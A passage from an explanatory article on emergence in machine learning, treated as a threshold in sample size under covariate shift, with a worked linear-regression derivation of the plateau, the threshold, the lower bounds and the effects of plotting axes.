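# Emergence as a threshold in sample size under distribution shift

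## Training error, task error and what counts as emergence

In machine learning, emergence means that a model performs near chance on a task up to some scale of training and clearly above chance beyond it. The scale may be the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used in training. Emergence with more data can arise when a model is trained on one kind of example and tested on another. As training examples accumulate, error on the first kind falls steadily, while error on the second stays flat until the amount of data passes a critical point and then starts to fall. Theorists can calculate that point for linear regression, but researchers still disagree about how often similar behavior occurs in large language models.

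OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, shows how different training and test can be. It learned by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of general text, much of it from the web. OpenAI then tested it on 2,000 random three-digit additions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that a search of the training text found only 17 of those problems. The full model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), got 80.2% of the additions right, while the next largest version, with 13 billion, got fewer than 10%. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it doesn't show how much other arithmetic the text contained. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling a memorised table.

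### Source and target

A distribution specifies how often each possible example occurs. The training data come from the source distribution, and the test data come from the target distribution. For GPT-3, the source was general text, and the target in this test was pairs of numbers below 1,000. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the source and target differ in how often inputs occur but each input has the same correct answer in both. Addition nearly fits this definition, because 417 + 385 has the same answer on a web page as on a test sheet, except where the web page is wrong.

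Covariate shift is a milder assumption than concept shift, where the answers themselves change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still states an impossibility result for it. If the source never produces a certain type of input and nothing else constrains the answers there, two target problems can match on every source example but have opposite answers on the missing inputs. No amount of source data can then distinguish them. More source data can help only if the source exercises the skill at least occasionally, or if the skill shares some structure with what the source does exercise.

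Answers usually contain noise, so even the best model makes some error. To exclude that error, excess risk is defined as a model's expected error minus the lowest expected error any model in its class could reach. "Source error" and "target error" mean excess risk on the source and target distributions. Researchers can rarely compute excess risk for language models, because nobody knows the lowest possible error on human text. They instead report pretraining loss, the average next-token prediction error on text like the training data, alongside a task score.

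### Directions in the data

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Training estimates the weights from n examples. When there are many inputs, perhaps more than there are examples, the data determine some combinations of weights well and others hardly at all.

If two inputs are a person's height and arm length, each measured from its average, they mostly rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is a table of how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors are new axes, and people's positions along one axis are uncorrelated with their positions along the other. In this example, one axis is roughly overall size, which varies a lot between people, and the other is roughly arm length relative to height, which varies little. Each axis is called a direction, and its eigenvalue is the variance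 along it. By convention, direction 1 has the largest variance.

Weights can be learned more quickly along directions with more variance. In ordinary least squares, the expected squared error of the weight along a direction is about s²/(n × v), where s² is the variance of the noise, n the sample size and v the variance along that direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore needs a hundred times the data for the same precision. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates the same effect with polynomials. When gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, fits a curve out of polynomials, it fits the smooth low-degree ones first and then uses the wigglier ones to fit what remains.

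Theorists often assume a power-law spectrum, in which direction i has variance i^(−a) with a greater than 1. For a = 2, directions 1, 10 and 100 have variances 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The condition on a keeps the total variance finite even with infinitely many directions. In that infinite case with a = 2, the first ten directions account for about 94% of the variance, and those after the hundredth account for about 0.6%. A model can therefore ignore nearly all of its directions and still do well on the source, provided the true weights in the ignored directions are not enormous.

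*Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. Its analysis depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions that n samples are enough to estimate well. Gradient descent gets close to the true weights in those directions, while its estimates stay near zero in the rest. The effective dimension rises as n grows.

What happens on the target depends on how the target weighs the same mistakes. If the target inputs also vary independently along the source's directions, the two errors are:

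- source error = sum over i of (source variance along i) × (error in weight i)²
- target error = sum over i of (target variance along i) × (error in weight i)²

Suppose a = 2 and the weight along direction 100 is wrong by 0.5. That mistake adds 0.000025 to the source error. If the target has variance 1 along the same direction, the mistake adds 0.25 to the target error, ten thousand times as much. Source error can therefore fall smoothly for a long time as the weights along directions 1 to 50 improve, while target error stays high until the weight along direction 100 improves. A plateau is a range of sample sizes over which target error hardly changes, and the threshold sample size, n0, is the sample size at its end. Liu and colleagues calculate n0 for one example. Their wider results concern worst-case, or minimax, risk, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest problem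 in a stated class.

It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. In the limit where networks are extremely wide and their parameters barely move during training, learning reduces to a form of regression with its own eigenvalues. Lavie and colleagues point out that practical networks often operate far from that limit and reshape their internal features as they learn. A network can therefore raise the "variance" of a feature the task needs, which a regression with fixed directions cannot do.

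### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as training grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that pretraining loss follows a power law in model size, in dataset size and in computation, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. For data the law reads loss = B × D^(−b), where D is the number of training tokens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

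log(loss) = log(B) − b × log(D),

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On axes where each step multiplies by ten, a power law is therefore a straight line, and researchers can extend the line from cheap small runs to expensive large ones.

The slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Doubling the data therefore cuts the loss by about 6% (a factor of 2^(−0.095)), and using ten times the data cuts it by about 20%.

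A later version, the Chinchilla law, adds a floor. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) sets it out, the loss is a sum of three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N the number of parameters and E the part that no amount of scaling removes. The line is straight only after subtracting E and whatever the model's limited size contributes. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once, which fails when developers train repeatedly on the same text.

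*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the data exponent to two measurable properties of human text. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the loss of small networks trained on random walks over a random graph still followed a power law, even though neither the walks nor the graph contained one. A power-law loss curve therefore does not imply a power-law spectrum in the data. It also does not show the error on a particular rare task, because the loss averages over everything in the text.

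### Emergence and the three scales

The most used definition of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which counts an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near random up to a critical scale and then rises well above random, so the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the alternatives. Some writers call an ability emergent if next-token training produces it without aiming at it. Others require evidence of a new internal mechanism, regardless of the shape of the performance curve.

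"Near random" and "well above" are open to interpretation even in the addition case. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit arithmetic emerges in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model answers fewer than a tenth of such problems correctly. Random guessing would almost never produce the right three-digit sum, so a few percent is above chance, but a reader looking for a usable skill would say it emerges at 175 billion.

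Wei and colleagues define emergence in terms of model size. They also count data as a measure of scale, but they plot abilities against computation and parameters because many model families use the same amount of training data at every size. GPT-3 is one such family. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Dividing the computation they list by 6N gives about 295 billion tokens for both the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. The jump in addition performance therefore happened with the amount of data held fixed, so it is evidence about parameters and computation and cannot establish a threshold in sample size.

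To find such a threshold, an experimenter has to hold the model fixed and vary the amount of data. More data means more computation, unless the experimenter trains longer on the smaller datasets. The amount of relevant data also depends on the mixing ratio, which is the fraction of the training data that comes from a given dataset. Ten billion tokens that are 0.1% arithmetic contain as much arithmetic as one billion tokens that are 1% arithmetic, though the arithmetic competes with more other material in the first case.

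*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-term formula to argue that data and parameters are only partly interchangeable. As D grows without limit, the last term vanishes but A/N^α remains. If the remaining loss is below what a larger model has reached, the small model will catch up given enough data, but if it is above, no amount of data will close the gap. Huang and colleagues present this as a motivating argument, since a power law fitted over a finite range need not hold at infinity. It does mean that a flat curve against data could indicate either that the threshold lies at a larger sample size or that the model is too small to have one.

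### Four shapes of curve

People describe different kinds of learning curves as "sudden". The table gives invented values for task error, with the plateau set at 1.

| Shape of curve | n0/10 | n0/2 | n0 | 2 × n0 | 10 × n0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True discontinuity | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Steep but smooth | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gradual, before scoring | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
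| The same gradual curve, scored pass or fail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a true discontinuity, the error takes no intermediate values, however closely the experimenter spaces the sample sizes. Strictly speaking, this occurs only in idealised limits. Zhao describes the usual situation as a series of smooth curves, one for each finite system, that approach a limiting curve with a sharp feature.

At a kink, the error is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The error in the table equals 1 up to the threshold n0 and n0/n after that, so its slope on log-log axes changes from 0 to −1 at n0, but with 10% more data than n0 the error has dropped only to 0.91. Liu and colleagues derive a bound of this general form for regression. Extrapolation can't predict a kink any more than it can predict a jump, because the flat stretch gives no indication of where it ends.

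The steep smooth curve in the table, 1/(1 + (n/n0)^4), covers nearly its whole range within a factor of four in data. If a laboratory trains only at sizes ten times apart, with one about a third of n0 and the next about three times n0, it will measure errors of 0.99 and 0.01, and the smooth curve will look like a sudden jump. Training at more closely spaced sizes would distinguish the two, but it takes more runs. Averaging can have the opposite effect and make real jumps look smooth. If each run jumps at a different sample size, depending on its seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights), the mean over many runs slopes gently even though no single run does.

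In the last case, the model improves gradually and the jump comes from the scoring rule. The table's final row counts any error above 0.5 as a failure and anything else as a success. A continuous metric, meaning a score that changes gradually with the model's output probabilities, would have shown the improvement. The choice of axes can also make steady improvement look sudden, even without a threshold. Accuracy that grows in exact proportion to data is 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% at successive tenfold steps, which looks like a sudden rise when the data axis is logarithmic.

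Much of the dispute over emergence depends on which of these curves each side has in mind. A smooth curve under a continuous metric is strong evidence against a true discontinuity, but not against a kink or a steep rise, since both are continuous. Someone who calls an ability emergent because nobody could have forecast it from smaller runs may be right even if the curve has no jump.

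## A threshold that can be calculated in linear regression

In linear regression, a short calculation can give the height of a plateau, the sample size at which it ends and the slope afterwards. Liu and colleagues give an example near the end of a paper that is mostly about the best possible algorithms under covariate shift. They prove upper and lower bounds on the target error in this example but report no simulation of it.

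### The source, the target and the true weights

The source has a power-law spectrum, with variance v_i = i^(−a) along direction i. One vector of true weights, w, generates the answers on both distributions:

answer = sum over i of w_i × (input along direction i) + noise.

The noise has mean zero and variance s². The vector w has Euclidean length at most 1. The learner has n source examples with their answers and no examples from the target.

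The target variance along direction i is

t_i = max(i, d0)^(−(1+r)a),

where d0 is the number of some chosen direction and r lies between −1 and 1/a. Because of the max, the first d0 directions all have the same target variance. Beyond d0 the target variance falls as a power law. With r = 0 it falls exactly as the source variance does, with negative r it falls more slowly, and with positive r it falls faster.

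For a = 2, r = 0 and d0 = 100, the variances are:

| Direction | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

A mistake in weight 100 therefore does as much damage on the target as an equal mistake in weight 1.

Before training, all the model's weights are zero, so it predicts zero for every input. Its source error is the sum of v_i × w_i², which is at most 1 and reaches 1 if the true weight lies entirely in direction 1. Its target error is at most d0^(−(1+r)a), or 0.0001 in the table, which is also the height of the plateau. During the plateau, then, the guarantee on the target is no better for a trained model than for an untrained one.

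The plateau of 0.0001 looks small only because the target inputs are small. If every target input were 100 times larger, every target error would be 10,000 times larger and the plateau would be at 1. Training would not change, since it uses only source data.

### How SGD works through the directions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a version of gradient descent that processes one example at a time. It starts with all weights at zero, and after each example it makes the change

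new weights = old weights − step size × (prediction − answer) × input.

On average over the random inputs, one such change multiplies the error in weight i by (1 − step size × v_i). After n examples with a fixed step size, the fraction of the starting error that remains is about

exp(−step size × n × v_i).

With a = 2 and a step size of 0.01, training on a million examples gives an exponent of −100 in direction 10, so nothing measurable remains of the starting error there. In direction 100 the exponent is −1 and 37% of the error remains, while in direction 1,000 it is −0.01 and 99% remains.

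SGD thus learns directions in order of source variance, with a cutoff near the direction k at which step size × n × v_k = 1. Beyond the cutoff, its weights stay close to zero, whatever the true weights are. The resulting error is called bias because it recurs whenever the training is repeated with fresh data. The squared error in the weight for direction i is about w_i², which adds v_i × w_i² to the source error and t_i × w_i² to the target error.

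In the directions that SGD does learn, noise in the answers leaves about the same squared error as in ordinary least squares, s²/(n × v_i). On the source this is multiplied by v_i, so every learned direction adds the same amount, s²/n. On the target, direction i adds

t_i × s²/(n × v_i).

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, proved bounds of this form for linear models trained with SGD on one distribution and evaluated on another. The cutoff in their bounds is also where the source variance falls to 1/(step size × number of samples), up to a logarithmic factor.

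The logarithm comes from the step-size schedule. With a constant step size, noise in the last few examples would keep disturbing the final weights, so the step size has to shrink during training. Liu and colleagues split the n examples into log2(n) equal stages and divide the step size by four after each stage. A million examples make about 20 stages of 50,000. Most of the movement toward the true weights happens early, and the later steps are so small that they mainly average out noise. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar schedule on a single distribution and finds that the effective sample size is roughly n/log(n).

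### How many directions n samples can support

A larger step size moves the cutoff to a later direction. That reduces bias but admits more noise. If SGD learns k directions, the noise adds k × s²/n to the source error. The bias is largest when the true weight lies entirely in the first direction that SGD has not learned, and it then adds about k^(−a). In the worst case, therefore,

source error ≈ k × s²/n + k^(−a).

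The first term grows with k and the second shrinks, and the sum is near its minimum where they are equal. Setting s² = 1 for simplicity, that gives k/n = k^(−a), or k^(a+1) = n. The effective dimension is therefore

k = n^(1/(a+1)),

and putting this back into either term gives

source error ≈ n^(−a/(a+1)).

For a = 2, the effective dimension is the cube root of n, so the model learns 10 directions from a thousand samples, 100 from a million and 1,000 from a billion. Learning twice as many directions takes eight times the data. The source error falls as n^(−2/3), which is a straight line on log-log axes, with no bend or jump at any sample size.

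The step size that puts the cutoff in the right place is n^(−1/(a+1)), which for a = 2 is 0.1 at a thousand samples and 0.01 at a million. Whoever trains the model has to choose it in advance, based on n. Each point on the learning curve in this example is therefore the end point of a separate training run with its own step size, not a stage in a single run.

The exponent is worse without this tuning. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021) gives a bound for SGD with a step size that does not depend on n, also with true weights of bounded length. The source error falls at least as fast as n^(−(a−1)/a), which is n^(−1/2) for a = 2. The cutoff is at n^(1/a) directions, which for a = 2 and a million samples is 1,000 directions instead of 100. Each direction adds 1/n of error from noise, so the total is about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for the tuned step size.

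The exponent also depends on the assumption about the true weights. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, used the same power-law spectrum but drew the true weights at random with an average square of 1 in every direction. The length of such a vector grows without bound as the number of directions increases. The bias is then the sum of all the variances beyond the cutoff, about k^(−a+1), rather than the single variance k^(−a), and the data term in the source error becomes n^(−(a−1)/a). In simulations averaged over 1,000 random draws, the fitted data exponents were 0.34 for a = 1.5 and 0.49 for a = 2, against predictions of 0.33 and 0.50. These results support the general picture of SGD on a power-law spectrum, but the simulations measured only source error.

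### The two regimes of the target error

On the target, by contrast, the worst-case bias does not start to fall until the cutoff k, the number of directions SGD has learned, passes d0. When k is less than d0, at least one of the first d0 directions is still missing, and if the true weight lies there, the bias on the target is d0^(−(1+r)a). This value is the same for every k below d0 because the first d0 directions all have the same target variance.

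Noise could still spoil the plateau by pushing the error above it. With the tuned step size, it does not. Adding up t_i × s²/(n × v_i) over the k learned directions, again with s² = 1, gives

d0^(−(1+r)a) × (1^a + 2^a + … + k^a)/n ≈ d0^(−(1+r)a) × k^(a+1)/((a+1)n).

Since k^(a+1) = n, this is the plateau height divided by (a+1), which is an extra third when a = 2. SGD also adds a little noise in the directions it has not learned, at most of the same order. The target error therefore stays within a constant factor of d0^(−(1+r)a).

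With a constant step size and a = 2, SGD would already have reached direction 100 at 10,000 samples, but the noise in the first 100 weights would add about 0.003 to the target error, roughly thirty times the error of predicting zero.

The plateau ends when the effective dimension reaches d0. Setting n^(1/(a+1)) = d0 gives the threshold sample size,

n0 ≈ d0^(a+1),

or s² × d0^(a+1) if the noise variance is not 1. Past n0, all the missing directions lie beyond d0, where the target variance falls with i. The worst-case bias is then k^(−(1+r)a), and substituting k = n^(1/(a+1)) gives n^(−(1+r)a/(1+a)). The noise adds an amount of the same order. The whole result, without constants and logarithms, is:

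- target error ≈ d0^(−(1+r)a) for n below d0^(a+1)
- target error ≈ n^(−(1+r)a/(1+a)) for n above d0^(a+1)

The two expressions agree at n = d0^(a+1), so the bound has a kink there and no jump.

The parameter r changes the height of the plateau and the slope after it, but not n0. For a = 2 and d0 = 100, r = 0 gives a plateau at 0.0001 and a later slope of −2/3, while r = −0.5 gives a plateau at 0.01 and a later slope of −1/3. The threshold is a million samples in both cases. The limits on r keep the formula valid. If r were −1 or less, the target variance would not fall beyond d0, and neither would the worst-case bias. If r were above 1/a, the early directions would dominate the noise past the threshold, and the error would fall as 1/n.

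The published proof contains some slips. One line gives the threshold's exponent the wrong sign, printing d0^(−a−1) instead of d0^(a+1), and part of the argument swaps the labels "bias" and "variance". Neither affects the result.

### Why no other method escapes the plateau

The calculation so far concerns SGD, but Liu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no other method can find the missing directions sooner. Their lower bound covers every method that uses n source examples, including methods that know the source and target variances exactly. A learner told in advance that the first 100 directions matter equally gains at most a constant factor.

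Suppose the true weights are drawn at random from a distribution the learner knows. A method's average error over such draws cannot exceed its error on the worst possible weights, so a lower bound on the average error is also a lower bound on the worst-case error.

To find that floor, Liu and colleagues use a version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical limit on how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. The learner has two sources of information about weight i. The source data supply an amount n × v_i/s². Knowing the distribution of the weights supplies an amount 1/f_i, where f_i measures how widely the draws spread along direction i. The expected squared error can't be smaller than one over the total information, so

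target error ≥ sum over i of t_i/(1/f_i + n × v_i/s²).

The f_i can be any positive numbers that add up to at most 1/π², a limit that comes from keeping the length of w below 1.

We can get a lower bound on the plateau by spreading the f_i evenly over the directions from d0/2 to d0, so that each is 2/(π² × d0). The prior information about each weight is then π² × d0/2. With s² = 1 and n no larger than d0^(a+1), the data add at most 2^a × d0 for each weight. Both amounts are proportional to d0, so the squared error in each weight is at least some constant divided by d0. Summing over the d0/2 weights gives a bound that doesn't depend on d0. For a = 2, the sum is at least 1/18 of the plateau height.

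The argument also explains the exponent a+1. A weight vector of length 1 spread over about d0 directions has a squared weight of about 1/d0 in each. Noise leaves a squared error of about d0^a/n in the weight along direction d0. The weight can be distinguished from this error only when d0^a/n is less than 1/d0, which means n must be greater than d0^(a+1). Low source variance accounts for a factor of d0^a, and the thin spread of the weights accounts for the remaining factor of d0. If the learner knew that the whole weight lay in direction 100, about 10,000 samples would be enough instead of a million. The worst case is therefore a problem with thinly spread weights, and it does not show how sharply the error drops for one fixed set of weights.

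An earlier result gives an independent check with much tighter constants. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) derives an exact formula for the worst-case target error of the best linear method when source and target vary along the same directions. A linear method is one whose estimated weights are weighted sums of the observed answers, which includes least squares and most of its common variants. The paper also proves that the best linear method's worst-case error is at most 1.25 times that of any method, linear or not. The best linear method starts from the least-squares estimate and shrinks each weight toward zero by an amount that depends on the target variance along that weight's direction.

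SGD's upper bound matches the lower bound only up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. The proof guarantees that SGD learns n^(1/(a+1)) / (ln n)^(3/a) directions. For a = 2 and a million samples, the divisor is about 51. If all the unstated constants are 1, this reduces the guarantee from 100 directions to about 2, and moves the guaranteed end of the plateau from a million samples to about 4 trillion. These figures are probably far too pessimistic, because the proof counts a direction as learned only after its squared starting error has shrunk by a factor of more than n². A simulation would show where SGD's threshold falls. The best possible method has no logarithmic gap, because neither its upper bound nor the lower bound contains a logarithm.

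### The worked case: a = 2, r = 0, d0 = 100

With these values and s² = 1, the threshold is 100³, or one million samples. The table compares the simple formulas, which omit constants and logarithms, to exact worst-case values calculated from Lei and colleagues' formula. The exact calculation assumes that the inputs in the sample vary exactly as the source distribution does.

| Samples | Effective dimension | Source error, simple formula | Source error, exact | Target error, simple formula | Target error, exact |
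|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.000097 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000,000 | 215 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.000014 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 | 0.0000008 |

According to the simple formulas, source error falls by a factor of 100 between a thousand and a million samples, while target error stays the same. Between a million and a billion samples, both fall by a factor of 100.

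The exact values show the same pattern, but with a more gradual bend. The target error has dropped by 3% at 10,000 samples, by 20% at 100,000 and by 58% at a million. The simple formula has a kink partly because it drops the constants, while the true worst-case curve bends over roughly a hundredfold increase in sample size. It still bends far more than the source curve, whose slope stays almost constant. Between a thousand and a million samples, the source error falls about 95-fold and the target error about 2.4-fold.

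The flat stretch occurs because the best linear method shrinks its estimates heavily when samples are few. At a thousand samples, it multiplies the least-squares estimates of the first 100 weights by 0.003, so it predicts almost zero. The factor rises to 0.18 at 100,000 samples, 0.5 at a million and 0.95 at a billion. A method designed to limit worst-case error on the target makes little use of its estimates below the threshold, because the noise in them could add more error than the information removes.

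Each entry in the table is a worst case over the true weights at that sample size, and the worst weights differ between rows and between source and target. At a thousand samples, the worst weights for the source lie mostly within the first twenty directions, while the worst weights for the target can lie anywhere in the first hundred. A single regression problem, whose true weights are fixed, therefore need not match both columns at every sample size.

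### The level of source error at which the plateau ends

At sample size n0 = d0^(a+1), the source error n^(−a/(a+1)) equals d0^(−a), which is the source variance of direction d0 (0.0001 in the worked case). The plateau therefore ends at a fixed level of source error as well as at a particular sample size.

The level is in one respect the more stable of the two. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, the threshold moves from one million samples to four million. The source error also falls more slowly, though, and at four million samples it is again 0.0001. Eliminating n from the two formulas leaves a relation that contains neither the sample size nor the noise:

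target error ≈ (the smaller of source error and d0^(−a))^(1+r).

As the source error falls, the target error stays flat until the source error reaches d0^(−a), then falls as a power of the source error. Several studies look for a similar relation between pretraining loss and task performance in language models, where nobody can derive it from first principles.

When r = 0, the plateau has to end at this level because the target variance is no larger than the source variance in any direction, as the table of variances shows for d0 = 100. Both errors are sums of the same squared mistakes, weighted by the corresponding variances, so no model can have a larger target error than source error. Once the source error drops below 0.0001, the target error must be below 0.0001 too. The lower bound prevents the worst-case target error from falling much sooner.

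Before that point, the missing directions contribute too little to the source error to be noticeable. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly over directions 51 to 100 and a model has learned none of them. This adds 0.0001 to the target error, which is the full height of the plateau, and about 0.0002 to the source error, because the average source variance of those directions is about 0.0002. At a thousand samples the worst-case source error is around 0.01, so the missing directions would make up about 2% of it. Their share becomes large only as the source error approaches 0.0001, when the plateau is about to end.

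The source curve also doesn't show where the threshold lies, because d0 does not appear in its formula. A second target with d0 = 200 has its threshold at eight million samples, where the source error is 0.000025. Training on the same source data for both targets gives the same source curve, so telling the two thresholds apart requires knowing how each target weights the directions.

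## How sharp the regression threshold is and what moves it

Past the kink at n0, the bound from Liu and colleagues follows an ordinary power law. They describe the target error in their example as dropping "rapidly" after the threshold, but the drop is rapid only compared with the plateau before it. For a = 2 and r = 0, halving the target error takes 2.8 times as much data, the same as for source error. Starting from a million samples, that means another 1.8 million, almost twice the length of the plateau. With r = −0.5, it takes eight times as much data.

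The exact worst-case curve is even gentler, falling by a factor of about three between one and ten million samples, compared with 4.6 for the simple formula.

### One problem with fixed weights

The worst-case curves allow different true weights at each sample size, so a single problem with fixed weights can behave differently.

The figures in the next table come from applying the bias and noise formulas for regression to two invented problems, not from a published paper. Both problems have a = 2, r = 0, d0 = 100 and a noise variance of 0.1. In the "even" problem, each of the first 100 directions has a squared weight of 1/100. In the "late" problem, directions 51 to 100 each have a squared weight of 1/50, and all other directions have a weight of zero. The method is principal component regression, which estimates the first k weights by least squares and sets the rest to zero. Here k is the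 cube root of n, rounded.

For the even problem, the target error as a fraction of the plateau is

(100 − k)/100 + 0.1 × (1² + 2² + … + k²)/n.

The first term is the weight still missing and the second is noise. At a thousand samples, k is 10, so the two terms are 0.90 and 0.04.

| Samples | Directions learned | Even: source error | Even: target error ÷ plateau | Late: source error | Late: target error ÷ plateau |
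|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0019 | 0.94 | 0.0012 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 0.00056 | 0.82 | 0.00042 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 0.00016 | 0.57 | 0.00024 | 1.03 |
| 125,000 | 50 | 0.00014 | 0.53 | 0.00024 | 1.03 |
| 250,000 | 63 | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| 500,000 | 79 | 0.00004 | 0.24 | 0.00007 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |

The even problem hardly has a plateau. Its target error has already fallen by 43% at 100,000 samples, a tenth of n0. The curve is steepest between there and n0, where the error falls 17-fold, much faster than the worst-case formula allows after the threshold, because the missing weight ends at direction 100. Past a million samples only noise remains and the error falls more slowly, to 1.5% of its plateau value at ten million.

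The late problem does have a flat stretch, which lasts until k passes 50 at 125,000 samples (n0/8). Its source curve is misleading because an untrained model, which predicts zero, has a source error of only 0.0002. The trained model's error at a thousand samples is about six times as large, and most of the later improvement is just shrinking noise.

Moving 5% of the total squared weight to direction 1, where the source variance is 1, fixes this. The untrained source error is then 0.05, and it falls to 0.0012 at a thousand samples and 0.00023 at 100,000. The target error is within 2% of the plateau at both sizes. A fixed problem can therefore combine a large, steady fall in source error with a flat target error, but only if nearly all of its weight lies in late directions.

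The threshold also depends on the choice of k. Setting k to the cube root of n suits a noise variance of 1. A method tuned to the lower noise would reach direction 100 at 100,000 samples, but its estimates would be noisier before that point.

Many methods also have a softer cutoff than this one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021), Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a formula for the target error of one fixed problem, averaged over random training sets. The formula covers ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They derived it with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formula's predictions closely matched simulations, including some with neural networks 2,000 units wide.

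In their formula, ridge regression learns on average a fraction

n × v_i / (n × v_i + κ)

of weight i, where v_i is the source variance and κ depends on the penalty, the spectrum and n. With a = 2, if direction 20 is half learned, then direction 10 is 80% learned and direction 40 is 20% learned. Suppose the half-learned direction is the k in the table. Leaving out noise, the even problem's target error at a thousand, ten thousand, 100,000 and a million samples is then 0.79, 0.58, 0.30 and 0.07 of the plateau. For the late problem it is 0.96, 0.84, 0.52 and 0.14. Ridge regression starts to learn the late directions earlier and finishes later, so the even problem loses what little plateau it had and the late problem keeps only a short one.

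### How the axes change the picture

The even problem's curve looks quite different on logarithmic and linear data axes. On a logarithmic axis, the three tenfold steps from a thousand to a million samples have equal widths, and the target error falls by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.54 of the plateau over them, so the curve seems to accelerate towards a sudden drop. On a linear axis, it falls fastest at the start. Nearly half of the total fall happens in the first eighth of the distance to n0, and the rest looks like diminishing returns. A reader who saw only the linear plot would have no reason to suspect a threshold.

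The late problem has a plateau on both logarithmic and linear axes, but its apparent length depends on the axis. It fills 70% of a logarithmic axis from a thousand to a million, and an eighth of a linear axis from zero to a million. If the linear axis ran to a billion, even the worst-case plateau would fill only a thousandth of it, and the curve would seem to drop immediately.

A logarithmic error axis exaggerates the end of the fall. The drop from 0.57 to 0.03 covers about half the height of a linear plot, but on a logarithmic plot it is five times as tall as the entire fall before it. Neither plot uses a pass-or-fail score, which can create an apparent jump by itself.

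### Targets without a plateau

The plateau depends on the first d0 directions having equal target variance. Liu and colleagues also analyse "r-smooth" targets, whose variance along direction i is at most a constant times v_i^(1+r). For true weights of bounded length and r below 1/a, the worst-case error over such a class falls steadily from the start, as n^(−(1+r)a/(1+a)) up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not involve d0, and the plateau example reaches it only after n0.

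When a = 2, r = −0.5 and the target variance along direction i is 1/i, the formula gives an error of 0.1 at a thousand samples and 0.01 at a million. The corresponding target with d0 = 100 has an error of 0.01 at both sizes. Its plateau is the early part of the power-law curve capped at 0.01. Equalising the first 100 variances reduces the early error without delaying later progress.

Targets in a class can have plateaus even when the bound for the class declines steadily. For example, the plateau target with r = 0 also meets the condition for a 0-smooth target. The theorem's rate describes the hardest target in the class, and the curve for the source distribution itself declines at that rate. An easier target can have a lower, flatter curve.

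The same target shows that a plateau can occur without an extreme shift, which usually means that the target varies along directions where the source hardly does. With r = 0, the target has less variance than the source along the first 99 directions and the same variance along all the others. The variance is still distributed very differently, with direction 1 carrying 61% of the source variance and 0.5% of the target variance.

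A target that stresses weak directions does not always produce a plateau either. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, studied sources with a few strong directions and many weak ones, and targets with substantial variance along the weak ones. They proved that the target error of principal component regression falls as 1/n, provided the true weights lie mainly in the strong directions. In some of these problems, the error of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n. Setting the weights in the weak directions to zero adds almost no error if the true weights there are close to zero.

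### Changing the training data

The threshold depends on how much information the training data give about each weight, which is n × v_i/s² for a single dataset. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that these amounts add up across datasets that share the same true weights. Up to constants, the worst-case error is then the sum over learned directions of target variance divided by total information, plus the largest target variance among the unlearned directions.

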